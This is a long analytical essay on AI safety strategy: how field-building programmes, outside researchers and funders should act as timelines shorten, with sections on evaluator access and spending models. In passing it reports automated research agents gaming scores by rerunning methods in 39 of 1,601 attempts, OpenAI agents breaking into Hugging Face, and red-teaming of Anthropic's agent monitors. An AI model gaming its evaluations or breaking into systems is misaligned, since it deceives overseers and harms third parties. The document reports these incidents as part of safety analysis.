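A programme can influence someone's career without being the reason they entered the field. Julian Hazell, then at Coefficient Giving, told Bergal he would probably have ended up in AI governance anyway, but a grant and a fellowship made him useful much sooner. If a programme brings someone in six months early, it adds six months of work, and two such people make up for a field-builder's lost year. Bringing someone in early adds much less than a whole career if transformative AI is decades away, but the difference is much smaller if it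 is three years away, and the extra work arrives early.

The best available estimate of a course's effect depends heavily on how many participants would have joined the field anyway. 80,000 Hours says that BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021 and that nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time AI safety roles. It assumes that the courses made each of those people about 10 per cent more likely to join, which gives nearly 100 additional careers from a team of seven. If the team had always had seven members, that would be about 35 years of staff time, or nearly three additional people per year of work. If the true effect were 2 per cent, the figure would be 0.6. Nobody has measured this percentage, but it determines whether BlueDot is closer to the good case or the poor case in the invented calculation.

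The 1,000 roles also need explaining, since they nearly equal the 2025 estimate of the whole field's size. The field may have grown quickly since then, or BlueDot may count jobs that the earlier estimate left out. Some students may also have had their jobs before taking the course.

In 2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 of them (46 per cent) replied. Of these, 49 per cent were working or interning on AI alignment or control, 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently, and 1.4 per cent were working on AI capabilities. If none of the alumni who didn't reply worked on safety, the share across all alumni would be about 36 per cent; if all of them did, it would be about 90 per cent.

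A high share would still not show that MATS caused it. MATS reports that 78 per cent of respondents thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but that figure combines two quite different answers. MATS also found that 30 per cent would have come without a stipend. Thomas-Walters points out that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field by another route.

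She proposes counting a placement as growth only if the person would not otherwise have got there and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. If either condition fails, the programme has only moved people around. None of the 17 programmes she audited has published a comparison group, and only two give a response rate for the survey behind their results.

Her remedy would take little extra work, because programmes already score their applicants. They could compare the people they only just accepted with those they only just rejected, and check from public profiles who was working on AI safety eighteen months later. Most programmes are too small to learn much alone and would have to pool their data. The comparison would also miss the strongest fellows. Someone who works with the training programme ML4Good says that, in their experience, these fellows often achieve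 more than the rest of the group combined. Thomas-Walters replies that such people are also the most likely to succeed without a fellowship. Kidd says that Coefficient Giving has made detailed internal assessments of MATS, but it has not published them.

### The case for moving safety staff into field-building

Despite this uncertainty, Bergal argues that the field has too few field-builders. She believes that many of the people larger safety organisations are now only just hiring would have more impact if they founded a capacity-building organisation or helped set its strategy early on. Her examples of these larger organisations include METR, Redwood Research, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic's safety teams.

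The argument for recruiting is that someone who spends a little time persuading an equally talented friend to enter the field for life almost doubles their own lifetime impact. This holds only if deliberate effort can change people's careers, and Bergal thinks the surveys and career stories show that it can. The recruiter's own work must also not have been exceptionally valuable, so Bergal limits her claim to marginal hires.

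The shortage of qualified applicants to run programmes supports her. 80,000 Hours reports that the policy institute IAPS received thousands of applications for one round of its fellowship, but heard from only a few qualified people when it advertised a job helping to run it. The estimated 2,000 research fellows in 2026 compare with only about 300 in other kinds of work. Even if another junior researcher adds little, a person who can manage researchers or run a programme may add a lot.

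Greenblatt agrees with Bergal that the field does too little of this work, and would also like researchers to spend more of their time on it. This is easier to justify when time is short, because researchers keep most of their direct work and can offer the mentoring that newcomers lack. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks anyone able to found such an organisation should strongly consider it, but doesn't know how many of the marginal hires could found one. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work. In 2021 she considered field-building several times more valuable than technical grantmaking, and she thinks the gap has since narrowed.

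One commenter on her essay expects AI to outperform top experts in 2028, and guesses that half of the people who start studying or working on AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Others reply that most of the field's impact comes from helping people understand the risks, or that able newcomers will use AI to learn faster. The commenter accepts that the argument is much weaker for policy and communications. For technical research, it has some support from the hiring managers MATS interviewed, who expect that within two to five years they will need fewer junior people to carry out the work and more people who can judge which research to pursue. A recruit who needs two years to become useful may therefore arrive when demand for their skills is already falling.

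Another worry is that training programmes supply people to the teams that make AI more capable. A defender of MATS imagines 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers. If a programme adds 500 people to each group, the ratio falls from 10:1 to 7:1. But the ratio is a poor measure of harm, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers could still make dangerous systems arrive sooner. The programme in this example helps only if 500 more safety researchers are worth more than the time lost. Someone at MATS gives more reassuring evidence in a reply, reporting that its alumni hold eight safety jobs for every capabilities job.

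This worry is more serious when applied to past field-building. Some commenters trace the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic partly to earlier efforts to interest people in AI risk, which could make field-building harmful overall. Bergal replies that anyone who blames field-building for these companies must also credit it with the movement that studies the danger. She adds that so many people and so much money have now entered AI for other reasons that new programmes can speed it up far less than the early ones could. Her reply is fairly convincing about future programmes but doesn't settle whether past ones did more harm than good. Habryka, another commenter, would judge programmes by the work they lead to. He expects harm from those that mostly lead to jobs where people are rewarded for building more powerful AI, and good from those that lead to work helping others understand what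 is happening.

Bergal's proposal is strongest for someone who can fill a long-vacant post or start a programme for people existing programmes do not serve. It is weaker for someone starting another fellowship for junior technical researchers, because mentors are scarce and demand for such researchers may fall before the fellows are ready.

### Field-building that can still work late

Field-building can still be worthwhile after the early years if recruits start useful work quickly. An experienced engineer, official or security specialist already has most of the skills for some safety jobs and mainly lacks knowledge of the field. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that a field-builder spends three months finding one such person, who starts useful work three months later and would not otherwise have moved into safety. The field-builder breaks even nine months after she began, when the recruit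 has worked for three months.

Some roles suit this approach better than others. Frontier labs have engineers who build safety measures into products without making the model worse at other things. MATS found that labs fill many of these roles from their own engineering staff, who already know the company's systems, so a field-builder who persuades a lab engineer to transfer can skip most of the training. In governance, the shortage that MATS's interviewees mentioned most often was direct experience of government, which a serving official has and a graduate needs years to acquire. The field gains less if that official leaves a post where she could have influenced AI policy.

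Hiring is the main obstacle. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with professionals who were trying to enter the field and had an average of 15 years' experience. It describes one senior candidate who went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, yet other posts stayed empty for months. A public health worker said several people had told her that former government employees were too rigid for AI work. If the candidate in the invented example faced an eight-month hiring process after the three-month search, the break-even would move from nine months to fourteen, even if she were useful on her first day.

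Field-builders can shorten that delay. Some employers told MATS they would like four-week work trials, which would let them assess four to five times as many candidates, though the candidates would produce less research. One interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety* recommends making an offer to the first candidate who meets every requirement, as large technology companies do. Faster hiring brings more mistakes, and a bad senior hire can seriously harm a small organisation. But an employer who expects transformative AI in two years loses a third of the remaining time by leaving a post empty for eight months.

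As time runs out, outreach to school pupils loses its value first. Bergal accepts that short timelines weaken the case for it, although a commenter has seen a few pupils become useful within a year. Courses and fellowships for junior technical researchers, and plans for new organisations to run them, lose their value next, perhaps two to three years before the decisions they are supposed to affect. Programmes that prepare people for policy or communications can remain worthwhile longer if participants already know how governments or the press work. With six months left, an eight-month hiring process would rule out almost all outside candidates, but a manager at a lab could still move an engineer from product work to safety.

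## Researchers outside the labs: what to study early and what to leave for later

An experienced researcher doesn't need the two years of training that a newcomer does, but her results still have to reach someone who can use them, and how long that takes depends on where she works and what she studies. She also has to consider whether AI systems will answer her question before anyone needs the answer. Whether an outside researcher's influence fades as transformative AI approaches depends on these choices. One group of outsiders has gained influence as the technology has become more dangerous.

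### Universities, institutes and evaluators

University researchers choose their own questions and train doctoral students, but they mostly study models that companies have already released. Independent institutes such as Redwood Research can change direction faster and usually train people through short fellowships. Evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research sometimes see companies' unreleased models and internal records, and in exchange accept limits on what they publish. The table gives only a rough comparison because individual groups differ a great deal.

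| | University group | Independent institute | Evaluator inside a lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag | Often years, because much of the effect comes through students | Months to a few years | Weeks to months after gaining access |
| Models | Mostly released ones | Mostly released ones | Some unreleased ones, within an agreed scope |
| Computing power | Usually scarce | Depends on grants | The lab may supply it |
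| Freedom to publish | Greatest | High | The lab can redact, and sometimes must approve |
| Training | Doctorates | Fellowships | Mostly its own staff |

The choice between a university and a company depends heavily on timelines. One researcher who chose a university thought academia was clearly better over 5 to 10 years for someone starting a tenure-track job, and over 10 to 15 years for someone starting a doctorate. The researcher accepted that a person inside the project that eventually builds transformative AI has more influence than an academic, but few people can tell in advance which project that will be.

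Greenblatt's figures for decision importance give a similar picture. A student who starts a five-year doctorate in January 2027 finishes at the end of 2031, when about 66 per cent of the total importance would still lie ahead. With the multipliers from *Timelines to what?*, which give early years more weight, the figure falls to 38 per cent. The student's actual loss is smaller, because she can publish useful research before she graduates. Her supervisor can also work on urgent questions throughout. A university is therefore a poor choice mainly for people whose plan depends on the degree itself, or on students they have yet to recruit.

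### Choosing a topic

Whatever the institution, a researcher can compare possible topics by asking four questions.

1. How long would the work take if each step had to wait for the one before?
2. Does it need models that don't exist yet?
3. Would a lab, or someone else with a decision to make, adopt the result?
4. Will AI do the work soon anyway?

Work should start early if it has many steps that each depend on the one before, a property Ord called serial depth. Suppose a new test for deception needs eight months of design, eight months of trials on different models and eight months of discussion before a company trusts it. If these steps can't overlap, work on a test needed in January 2029 has to start by January 2027.

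Projects that consist mostly of programming and running experiments may be better left until AI agents can do more of the work. Suppose a researcher could finish one large project in seven months. Alternatively, she could write a detailed plan for it, spend six months on ten small projects, and then have agents complete the large one in two months. She would then have eleven results after eight months instead of one after seven. Waiting fails if the agents improve more slowly than she expected, so it suits projects that nobody needs urgently.

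Researchers can often do part of the work now on a topic that depends on future models. They can decide what a test should measure, write the software and practise on current systems, then take the measurement once the dangerous model exists. They can do little of this for a theory about how a particular future design will fail, because that design may never appear.

It is hard to predict from outside which safety methods labs will adopt. A method is more likely to spread if it uses little computing power, leaves the model as useful as before and comes with code that a lab's engineers can run. Before starting, a researcher can easily ask the likely users whether they would adopt it. A researcher who finds no interested lab may still have a good project if a regulator would use the result, or if it would show the public that a company's safeguards don't work.

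### When AI will do the work anyway

Suppose a piece of research is worth *V* if nobody else does it, and AI has a probability *p* of doing it before the decision it would inform. If AI does it in time, today's work adds nothing, so the expected value of doing it now is *V*(1 − *p*). A 50 per cent chance halves the value, and a 90 per cent chance reduces it to a tenth. Moving from 90 to 95 per cent halves the remaining value, which makes it hard to estimate because few people can tell those two probabilities apart.

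The values and probabilities below are invented.

| Topic | Value if AI doesn't do it | Chance that AI does it in time | Value now |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new rule for sharing resources in space | 20 | 95% | 1 |
| A training fix for a failure with good benchmarks | 10 | 90% | 1 |
| A way to measure a failure that nobody measures yet | 6 | 50% | 3 |
| A test that a company needs within a year | 4 | 10% | 3.6 |

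After the discount, the topic with the largest initial value ties for last, and the one with the smallest comes first. But a large discount doesn't rule a topic out. If the space rule were worth 100, it would rank above everything else in the table even with a 95 per cent discount.

The field as a whole should also keep some people on topics that AI will probably take over. A common assumption about diminishing returns is that each time the work already done on a topic doubles, the value of another hour on it halves. On that assumption, if the chance that AI takes over a topic (*p*) is 50 per cent, the topic should get half as much total work as an equally important one that AI will not take over. If *p* is 90 per cent, it should get a tenth as much.

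It is hard to be more than 90 per cent confident that AI will do a given piece of research in time. A company might keep its best systems from outsiders, or AI might become excellent at engineering long before it becomes good at philosophy. People may also need the answer earlier than expected, because ideas take time to spread before anyone acts on them. But very fast progress would make some tasks so easy that somebody would almost certainly do them, and confidence above 90 per cent is more reasonable for those tasks than for ones that AI could only just manage.

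AI might add less to safety research than its raw speed implies. In an optimistic scenario of Greenblatt's, safety researchers get one year with AI that makes them three times as fast and another with AI that makes them ten times as fast, but they lose half the benefit to delays in using the systems and to difficulties particular to safety work. He estimates that this would leave about six extra years' worth of progress, which is a lot for routine engineering but may be too little for a research programme that needs decades.

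The formula also affects how to do a project. If a project matters only when AI help fails to arrive, the researcher should design it for that situation and not rely on a future AI assistant to finish it. Multiplying by 1 − *p* would be a mistake for work that makes automated research more reliable, such as finding ways to check results that people can't easily judge, because that work becomes more useful as AI does more of the research.

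### What automated researchers have done

The most direct evidence about *p* for technical safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a study that Chen, Wen and Kirchner, fellows at Anthropic, published in August 2026. They had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models, including deception, helping with harmful requests, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

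For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each of these agents proposed a training method, wrote it up before seeing any result, and trained a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model, and the agents shared their results and tried again.

The score measured the fraction of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closed: (new score − old score) / (1 − old score). A model that goes from 0.4 to 0.7 on a benchmark closes half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it failed to improve even one of them.

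According to Anthropic, the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing 26 to 96 per cent of the gap. Their leading methods also improved behaviour on unseen benchmarks, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 human researchers with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety supplied 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on them. The best automated method took an average of 6.4 hours to beat the best human idea, and it did so on all seven failures. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers earned $150 an hour. At these rates, five agents running for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding the GPUs, compared with $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours.

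The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The agents took the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the humans couldn't see how their ideas scored and revise them. Comparing averages also makes the best human idea look much weaker than it was. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed an average of 85 per cent of the gap across runs, while six human researchers averaged 20 per cent. But it also reports that the best automated method did only 20 per cent better than the best human one, which would mean that the best human idea closed somewhere between 60 and just over 70 per cent.

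In the same experiment, Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two sets performed about equally well, so a researcher who supplies only a first idea seems to add little for failures like these.

The agents still depended on earlier human work. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods used one published technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent, although they ran each version only once. People had also built the benchmarks. When the agents optimised for a single benchmark, their gains did not generalise, so the choice of what to measure mattered a great deal.

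Chen and colleagues may also have missed some damage to the models. They rejected methods that clearly reduced general ability, but their tests were too small to detect a fall of less than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops could be noise, but a company that sells a model would want to know whether they are real before using the method.

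They also caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those, an agent ran the same method again to try to get a higher score by chance. No cheating attempt became a reported result, but these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a more capable agent might.

In an early test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours correcting an unfinished version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet was optimising against the same kind of automated audit that produced the score, so the two figures are weaker evidence about behaviour in real use than they appear.

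All this supports a high *p*, perhaps 90 per cent, for correcting failures that several good benchmarks already measure and that show up in short, cheap experiments. An earlier Anthropic study also found that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision. Neither study provides much evidence about research whose success no benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when an AI agent works for days, and they note that agents have nothing to optimise for when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark.

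Outside researchers who now design training fixes should therefore consider moving to finding new failures, measuring them and checking automated research. This work doesn't require a large budget, since each attempt in the main study used one GPU for half an hour, and Anthropic has released the software. AI may learn to build good benchmarks too, so this advice could change within a few years.

### Whether work on today's models is worth doing

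Some safety researchers think most of the real work can only happen once dangerous models exist, because earlier experiments use poor substitutes for them. On one version of this view, 90 per cent of the work will take place after a company trains the first model that could cause a catastrophe and before it lets its own staff use that model. If this is right, an outsider without access during that period will miss most of the work.

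People who hold this view can still favour doing experiments now. Safety researchers' time will be extremely scarce during that period, because there may be few of them inside the company and each day of delay could cost it a fortune. Months of work now may be worthwhile if they save a few days then. A team that had run experiments earlier would already know which technique to try first and who is good at which work, and it would have software to reuse.

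Weak experiments could mislead researchers. A technique that works on today's models might fail on more capable ones, and a team that trusted the old result could be slower to notice the failure than a team that had never seen it. Junior researchers may be especially likely to take numbers literally that their senior colleagues regard as rough. There may also be no clear moment when the real work begins, if companies gradually add parts to a system until the whole becomes dangerous.

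I would expect this disagreement to matter less for some outputs than for others.

A precise figure for how often a 2026 model deceives its users will soon be out of date, but a good definition of deception, a working test for it and a team that companies trust can all remain useful after the model is replaced. The history of dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do serious harm, is a useful way to check this claim because the work began with models too weak to be very dangerous.

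### How capability testing reached the labs

In early 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-4, a team called ARC Evals tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help. GPT-4 was not effective at this. The team became METR later that year. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR says its work on GPT-4 and Claude consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations under a non-disclosure agreement and did not provide meaningful oversight.

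The method spread anyway. In September 2023 Anthropic published the first scaling policy, a commitment to test its models for dangerous abilities and strengthen its safeguards as those abilities grew. Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for helping to develop the commitments. OpenAI published a similar framework in December, and by December 2025 enough companies had such policies for METR to publish a comparison of what they had in common.

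Access improved more slowly. In a comment on *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a member of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio wrote that the group wanted to test models before release but depended on each lab to arrange it. By 2025, OpenAI was giving outside testers early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates, according to its answers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025). For a review of an Anthropic risk report that year, METR received internal documents and written answers and interviewed key employees. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities.

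METR's role grew again after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July. It investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research and published its findings in August. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. Such tests also don't show how a company uses a model internally or whether its monitoring covers every use.

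On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to giving outside evaluators access like an employee's, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The pledges came about three and a half years after the GPT-4 pilot. A method developed outside the labs had become part of company policy, and its developers were about to gain more access than they had ever had.

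METR deserves only part of the credit. The labs had strong reasons to test their own models, and the summer's incidents put them under political pressure. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* treats OpenAI's reference to a White House accord on independent assessment as an admission that this pressure had forced it to act. Without METR, the companies might have invited different evaluators. METR's early work probably changed who had the skill and reputation to be invited, and what they knew to look for.

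### Whether the companies kept their pledges

Within five weeks, Anthropic had a METR team working with employee-like access, which it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

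In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. The terms vary considerably between evaluators.

| Evaluator and company | Work and access | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Broad access, excluding customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | No veto over findings, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question |
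| SecureBio at Anthropic | Reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, studying whether models try to subvert safeguards | OpenAI can request redactions, and must confirm what employees say unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December, studying OpenAI's own alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

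OpenAI's pilots fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that the evaluators can't use the company's Slack, that OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. METR's assessment covers a single large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than what METR proposed.

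Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed also see the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. They may resent the company, but they had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face report, and one had seen evaluators negotiate over small improvements in access. The pilots could still lead to something better. OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin a broader assessment in early 2027, though they haven't settled the details.

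Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise, but it still limits what METR can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Readers must largely trust METR's judgement, so METR's independence is important.

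Independence is a bigger concern with other evaluators. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against this kind of commercial tie. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and must approve the staff.

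Under the published terms, evaluators get information and can speak publicly, but they can't stop a release. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions. The access is also voluntary, so a company could withdraw it during crunch time, when it would matter most.

A researcher who wants to work inside a lab without being employed by it can probably get there sooner by joining an established evaluator than by founding one, because the companies have mostly chosen organisations they already knew. Researchers elsewhere can contribute by writing tests for those evaluators to use. Transluce may run some of its own tools and evaluations on OpenAI's models, so it could run a good test from a university on an unreleased model even if the test's author never works inside the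 lab.

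## Funders: how fast to spend

Funders can move money between projects much faster than a researcher can change fields, and unspent money earns a return. But money only helps AI safety once someone has found a project, hired people and given them time to work. If the important decisions are made before that work is done, the money has lost its value for this purpose, however well it was invested. Funders therefore have to choose how much of their capital to spend each year.

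### A model of the spending rate

In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) tried to calculate the best rate of spending. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money set aside for AI risk and wants to maximise the chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people at most mental work) goes well. The funder can buy research, which includes knowledge and skilled researchers, or influence over how AI is developed, through personal contacts or laws.

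Capital, *M*, grows at a rate *r* and shrinks as the funder spends *x* a year on research and *y* a year on influence. With *M*′ for the yearly change in *M*, the first equation is:

*M*′ = *rM* − *x* − *y*

Cook assumed a starting sum of $4 billion and a growth rate that falls from 20 to 8.5 per cent a year. The high starting rate reflects how fast the effective altruism community's money grew in the past, partly through new donors.

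With his guesses filled in, the stock of research, *R*, changes like this:

*R*′ = *x*^0.3 − 0.03*R*

The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's spending produces only 23 per cent more research. If the funder waits five years while the money grows at 20 per cent a year, it will have 2.5 times as much, but spending it all in one year will buy only 31 per cent more research than the original sum would have bought in one year. A long wait followed by a burst of spending is therefore a poor plan. The last term means that about 3 per cent of existing research becomes irrelevant each year.

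Influence, *I*, has a similar equation:

*I*′ = *c* × *y*^0.2 × *I*^0.3 − 0.25*I*

Returns diminish faster here, since doubling the spending adds only 15 per cent. People who already have influence find it easier to gain more, which is why the formula includes *I*^0.3. But influence also loses half its value in 2.8 years, because the companies a funder influences may fall behind. Cook set the competition factor, *c*, at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and assumed it would eventually fall to 0.02, when influence would cost 50 times what it did in 2015.

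The two stocks combine into a level of preparedness, *S*:

*S* = (*γR*^*ρ* + (1 − *γ*)*I*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

Here *γ* is the weight on research, and *ρ* is how easily research can replace influence. Cook chose 0.3 for *ρ*, so plenty of research makes up only partly for a lack of influence. Preparedness then determines the chance of success, *Q*, if AGI arrives at that moment:

*Q* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

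The chance of success again follows a logistic curve, with steepness *l* and a value of 50 per cent when *S* equals *S*₀, so extra work raises it most when *S* is near *S*₀. A funder with little money may therefore do best to save until it can reach this steep part of the curve, while a rich funder should start spending immediately to get there.

The model multiplies the chance of success in each year by the probability that AGI arrives that year, discounts the result by 2 per cent a year for other catastrophes, and adds up the yearly figures. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

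Cook and Corlouer also allowed for a "fire alarm", a moment when the funder learns that AGI is only months away and starts spending what is left. In the short version of the alarm, the funder manages to spend 10 per cent of the money over six months. Funders might doubt that the alarm was real, or be unable to sell their assets in time. The main results do not include the alarm.

### What the model recommended in 2022

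The best average spending rates for 2022–2030 depended on the median date for AGI and on how hard it would be to make AGI safe.

| Difficulty | Median 2030 | Median 2040 | Median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | about 25% a year | about 18% | about 15% |
| Medium | about 30% | about 12% | about 10% |
| Hard | about 35% | about 8% | 5–6.5% |

Cook and Corlouer estimated that the community was spending at most 3 per cent of its capital a year on AI risk. They tentatively concluded that it should spend at least 5 per cent, and in some cases up to 35 per cent. In most cases, the best schedule did 5 to 15 per cent better than spending only the return on the capital. These are relative gains, so a 30 per cent chance of success would become 31.5 to 34.5 per cent.

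The top of the range is much less well supported than the bottom. The model has around 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook said he had thought about each of his guesses for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". When he later let nearly all the inputs vary at random, the best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, the best plan was to spend about 8 per cent a year until 2030 and 6 per cent afterwards.

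In an earlier, simpler model from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, shorter timelines also justified faster spending, but the best rate never exceeded 5 per cent a year, even when the median estimate for AGI's arrival was only ten years away. One likely reason is that the model counted money left over after AGI arrives safely as valuable. In an earlier draft that gave leftover money no value, the best plan was to spend far more each decade, and sometimes everything at once. Funders who also care about poverty or animal welfare, and expect money to remain useful after transformative AI, therefore have a reason to spend more slowly than Cook and Corlouer recommended.

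One reader pointed out that a funder who controls only part of the money has to predict how other funders and AI companies will react, which turns the question into a game-theory problem that is much harder to solve. Cook replied that because the community shares a goal, treating it as a single funder was a reasonable approximation. That approximation was easier to defend in 2022 than it is now that several new groups hold large fortunes.

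The same reader found an error in how Cook modelled the fire alarm, which makes the value of spending after the alarm depend on the unit of money. Cook used an exponent of 0.3 for research before the alarm and 0.05 after it. If money is measured in millions, $100 million spent after the alarm has about a third of the effect of the same sum spent before it (100^0.05 against 100^0.3). If money is measured in billions, it has 1.8 times the effect. The error doesn't affect the main results, but it undermines the finding that a short alarm improves the outcome by 36 per cent and a long one by 56 per cent.

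Another reader suspected that spending much faster would do harm, for instance by giving the community a reputation for waste, or that funders had already funded every worthwhile project. The model can't represent either possibility because it assumes an endless supply of projects, each slightly worse than the last.

The recommendations are now four years old, and some of the inputs soon became outdated. More than half of the wealth used to estimate starting capital belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed the month after publication. In the model, halving the starting capital lowers the measure of success by 31 per cent.

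Timelines have also shortened. In 2022, a median of 2030 was eight years away. Kokotajlo's median of 2030 is now about four years away, which is closer than any case in the table. Ord's median of 2038 falls between the first two columns. Anyone using the table today should go by the number of years remaining rather than the dates.

### How the best split changes

A smaller example shows what the choice depends on. A funder has $100 million to spend now or in five years, by which time any savings will have grown by half. With probability *p*, transformative AI arrives before then and the savings achieve nothing. Within each period, results grow with the square root of spending, so four times the money does twice the good. The same sum spent in five years achieves *k* times as much as it would now.

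If the funder spends *x* million now, the expected result is √*x* + (1 − *p*) × *k* × √(1.5 × (100 − *x*)). The best choice is *x* = 100 / (1 + 1.5*k*²(1 − *p*)²), which gives these amounts to spend now:

| Chance of early arrival | Late money half as effective | Equally effective | Twice as effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $81 million | $51 million | $21 million |
| 50% | $91 million | $73 million | $40 million |
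| 80% | $99 million | $94 million | $81 million |

How fast a funder should spend depends about as much on how effective later spending will be as on when transformative AI arrives. Given a 50 per cent chance of early arrival, a funder who expects money spent later to be twice as effective as money spent early should save most of the fund, while one who expects it to be half as effective should spend nearly all of it early.

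Spending slightly too much or too little now makes little difference. In the middle case, spending anything from $50 million to $90 million now falls less than 3 per cent short of the best result. Spending only $20 million falls 15 per cent short, about the same as spending everything now.

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, found a similar pattern in the full model. He compared a short timeline (median 2027) with a medium one (median 2039). A funder who moved from near certainty in the medium timeline to near certainty in the short one, and changed the spending plan to match, gained about 40 per cent. A funder who made the opposite change gained about 20 per cent. Changes of less than 10 percentage points in the funder's confidence made almost no difference.

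His results aren't entirely consistent. The worked example gives 35 per cent for the larger gain, but elsewhere he writes that people wrongly confident in short timelines have the most to gain. The safer conclusion is that more forecasting is worth funding when it could overturn a confident view, and that a funder who already gives both timelines a fair chance can stop refining the odds and make grants.

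### How much money there is now

Coefficient Giving has sped up its grantmaking a great deal since 2022. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports commitments of $168 million for technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. Commitments for 2026 were on track to exceed $1 billion, including $352 million in August alone, about as much as in all of 2025. One grant of $160 million went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving.

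Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Forbes India's *Change agents* put their wealth in late 2025 at about $11 billion, with roughly another $10 billion in their foundation. Cook and Corlouer assumed that a sixth of such wealth was meant for AI risk when they estimated the spending rate in 2022. On the same assumption, spending $1 billion in a single year would use nearly 30 per cent of the AI share. If the couple now intend half of their fortune for AI, that spending would use about 10 per cent.

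Both figures overstate yearly spending, because recipients will use some of the money over two or three years and other donors contribute part of it. Even so, this funder's spending rate has probably risen from well below the rates in the 2022 table to within their range. In remarks published by Stanford PACS, a centre for the study of philanthropy, Tuna says the couple are approaching a "spend-down rate", which would eventually use up their fortune.

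Much larger sums are tied up in shares of AI companies. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*). Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 added several more pools of money, which *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes in detail.

| Holder | Approximate value | When the money can move |
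|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $167 billion (end of 2025) | Gave about $41 million in grants in 2025 |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion (23 November 2026) | No timetable announced |
| Anthropic employees' pledges, with the company's match | $70 billion (same date, estimated) | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Anthropic's seven co-founders | $112 billion (at the listing price) | Some shares after about six months, the rest within a year |

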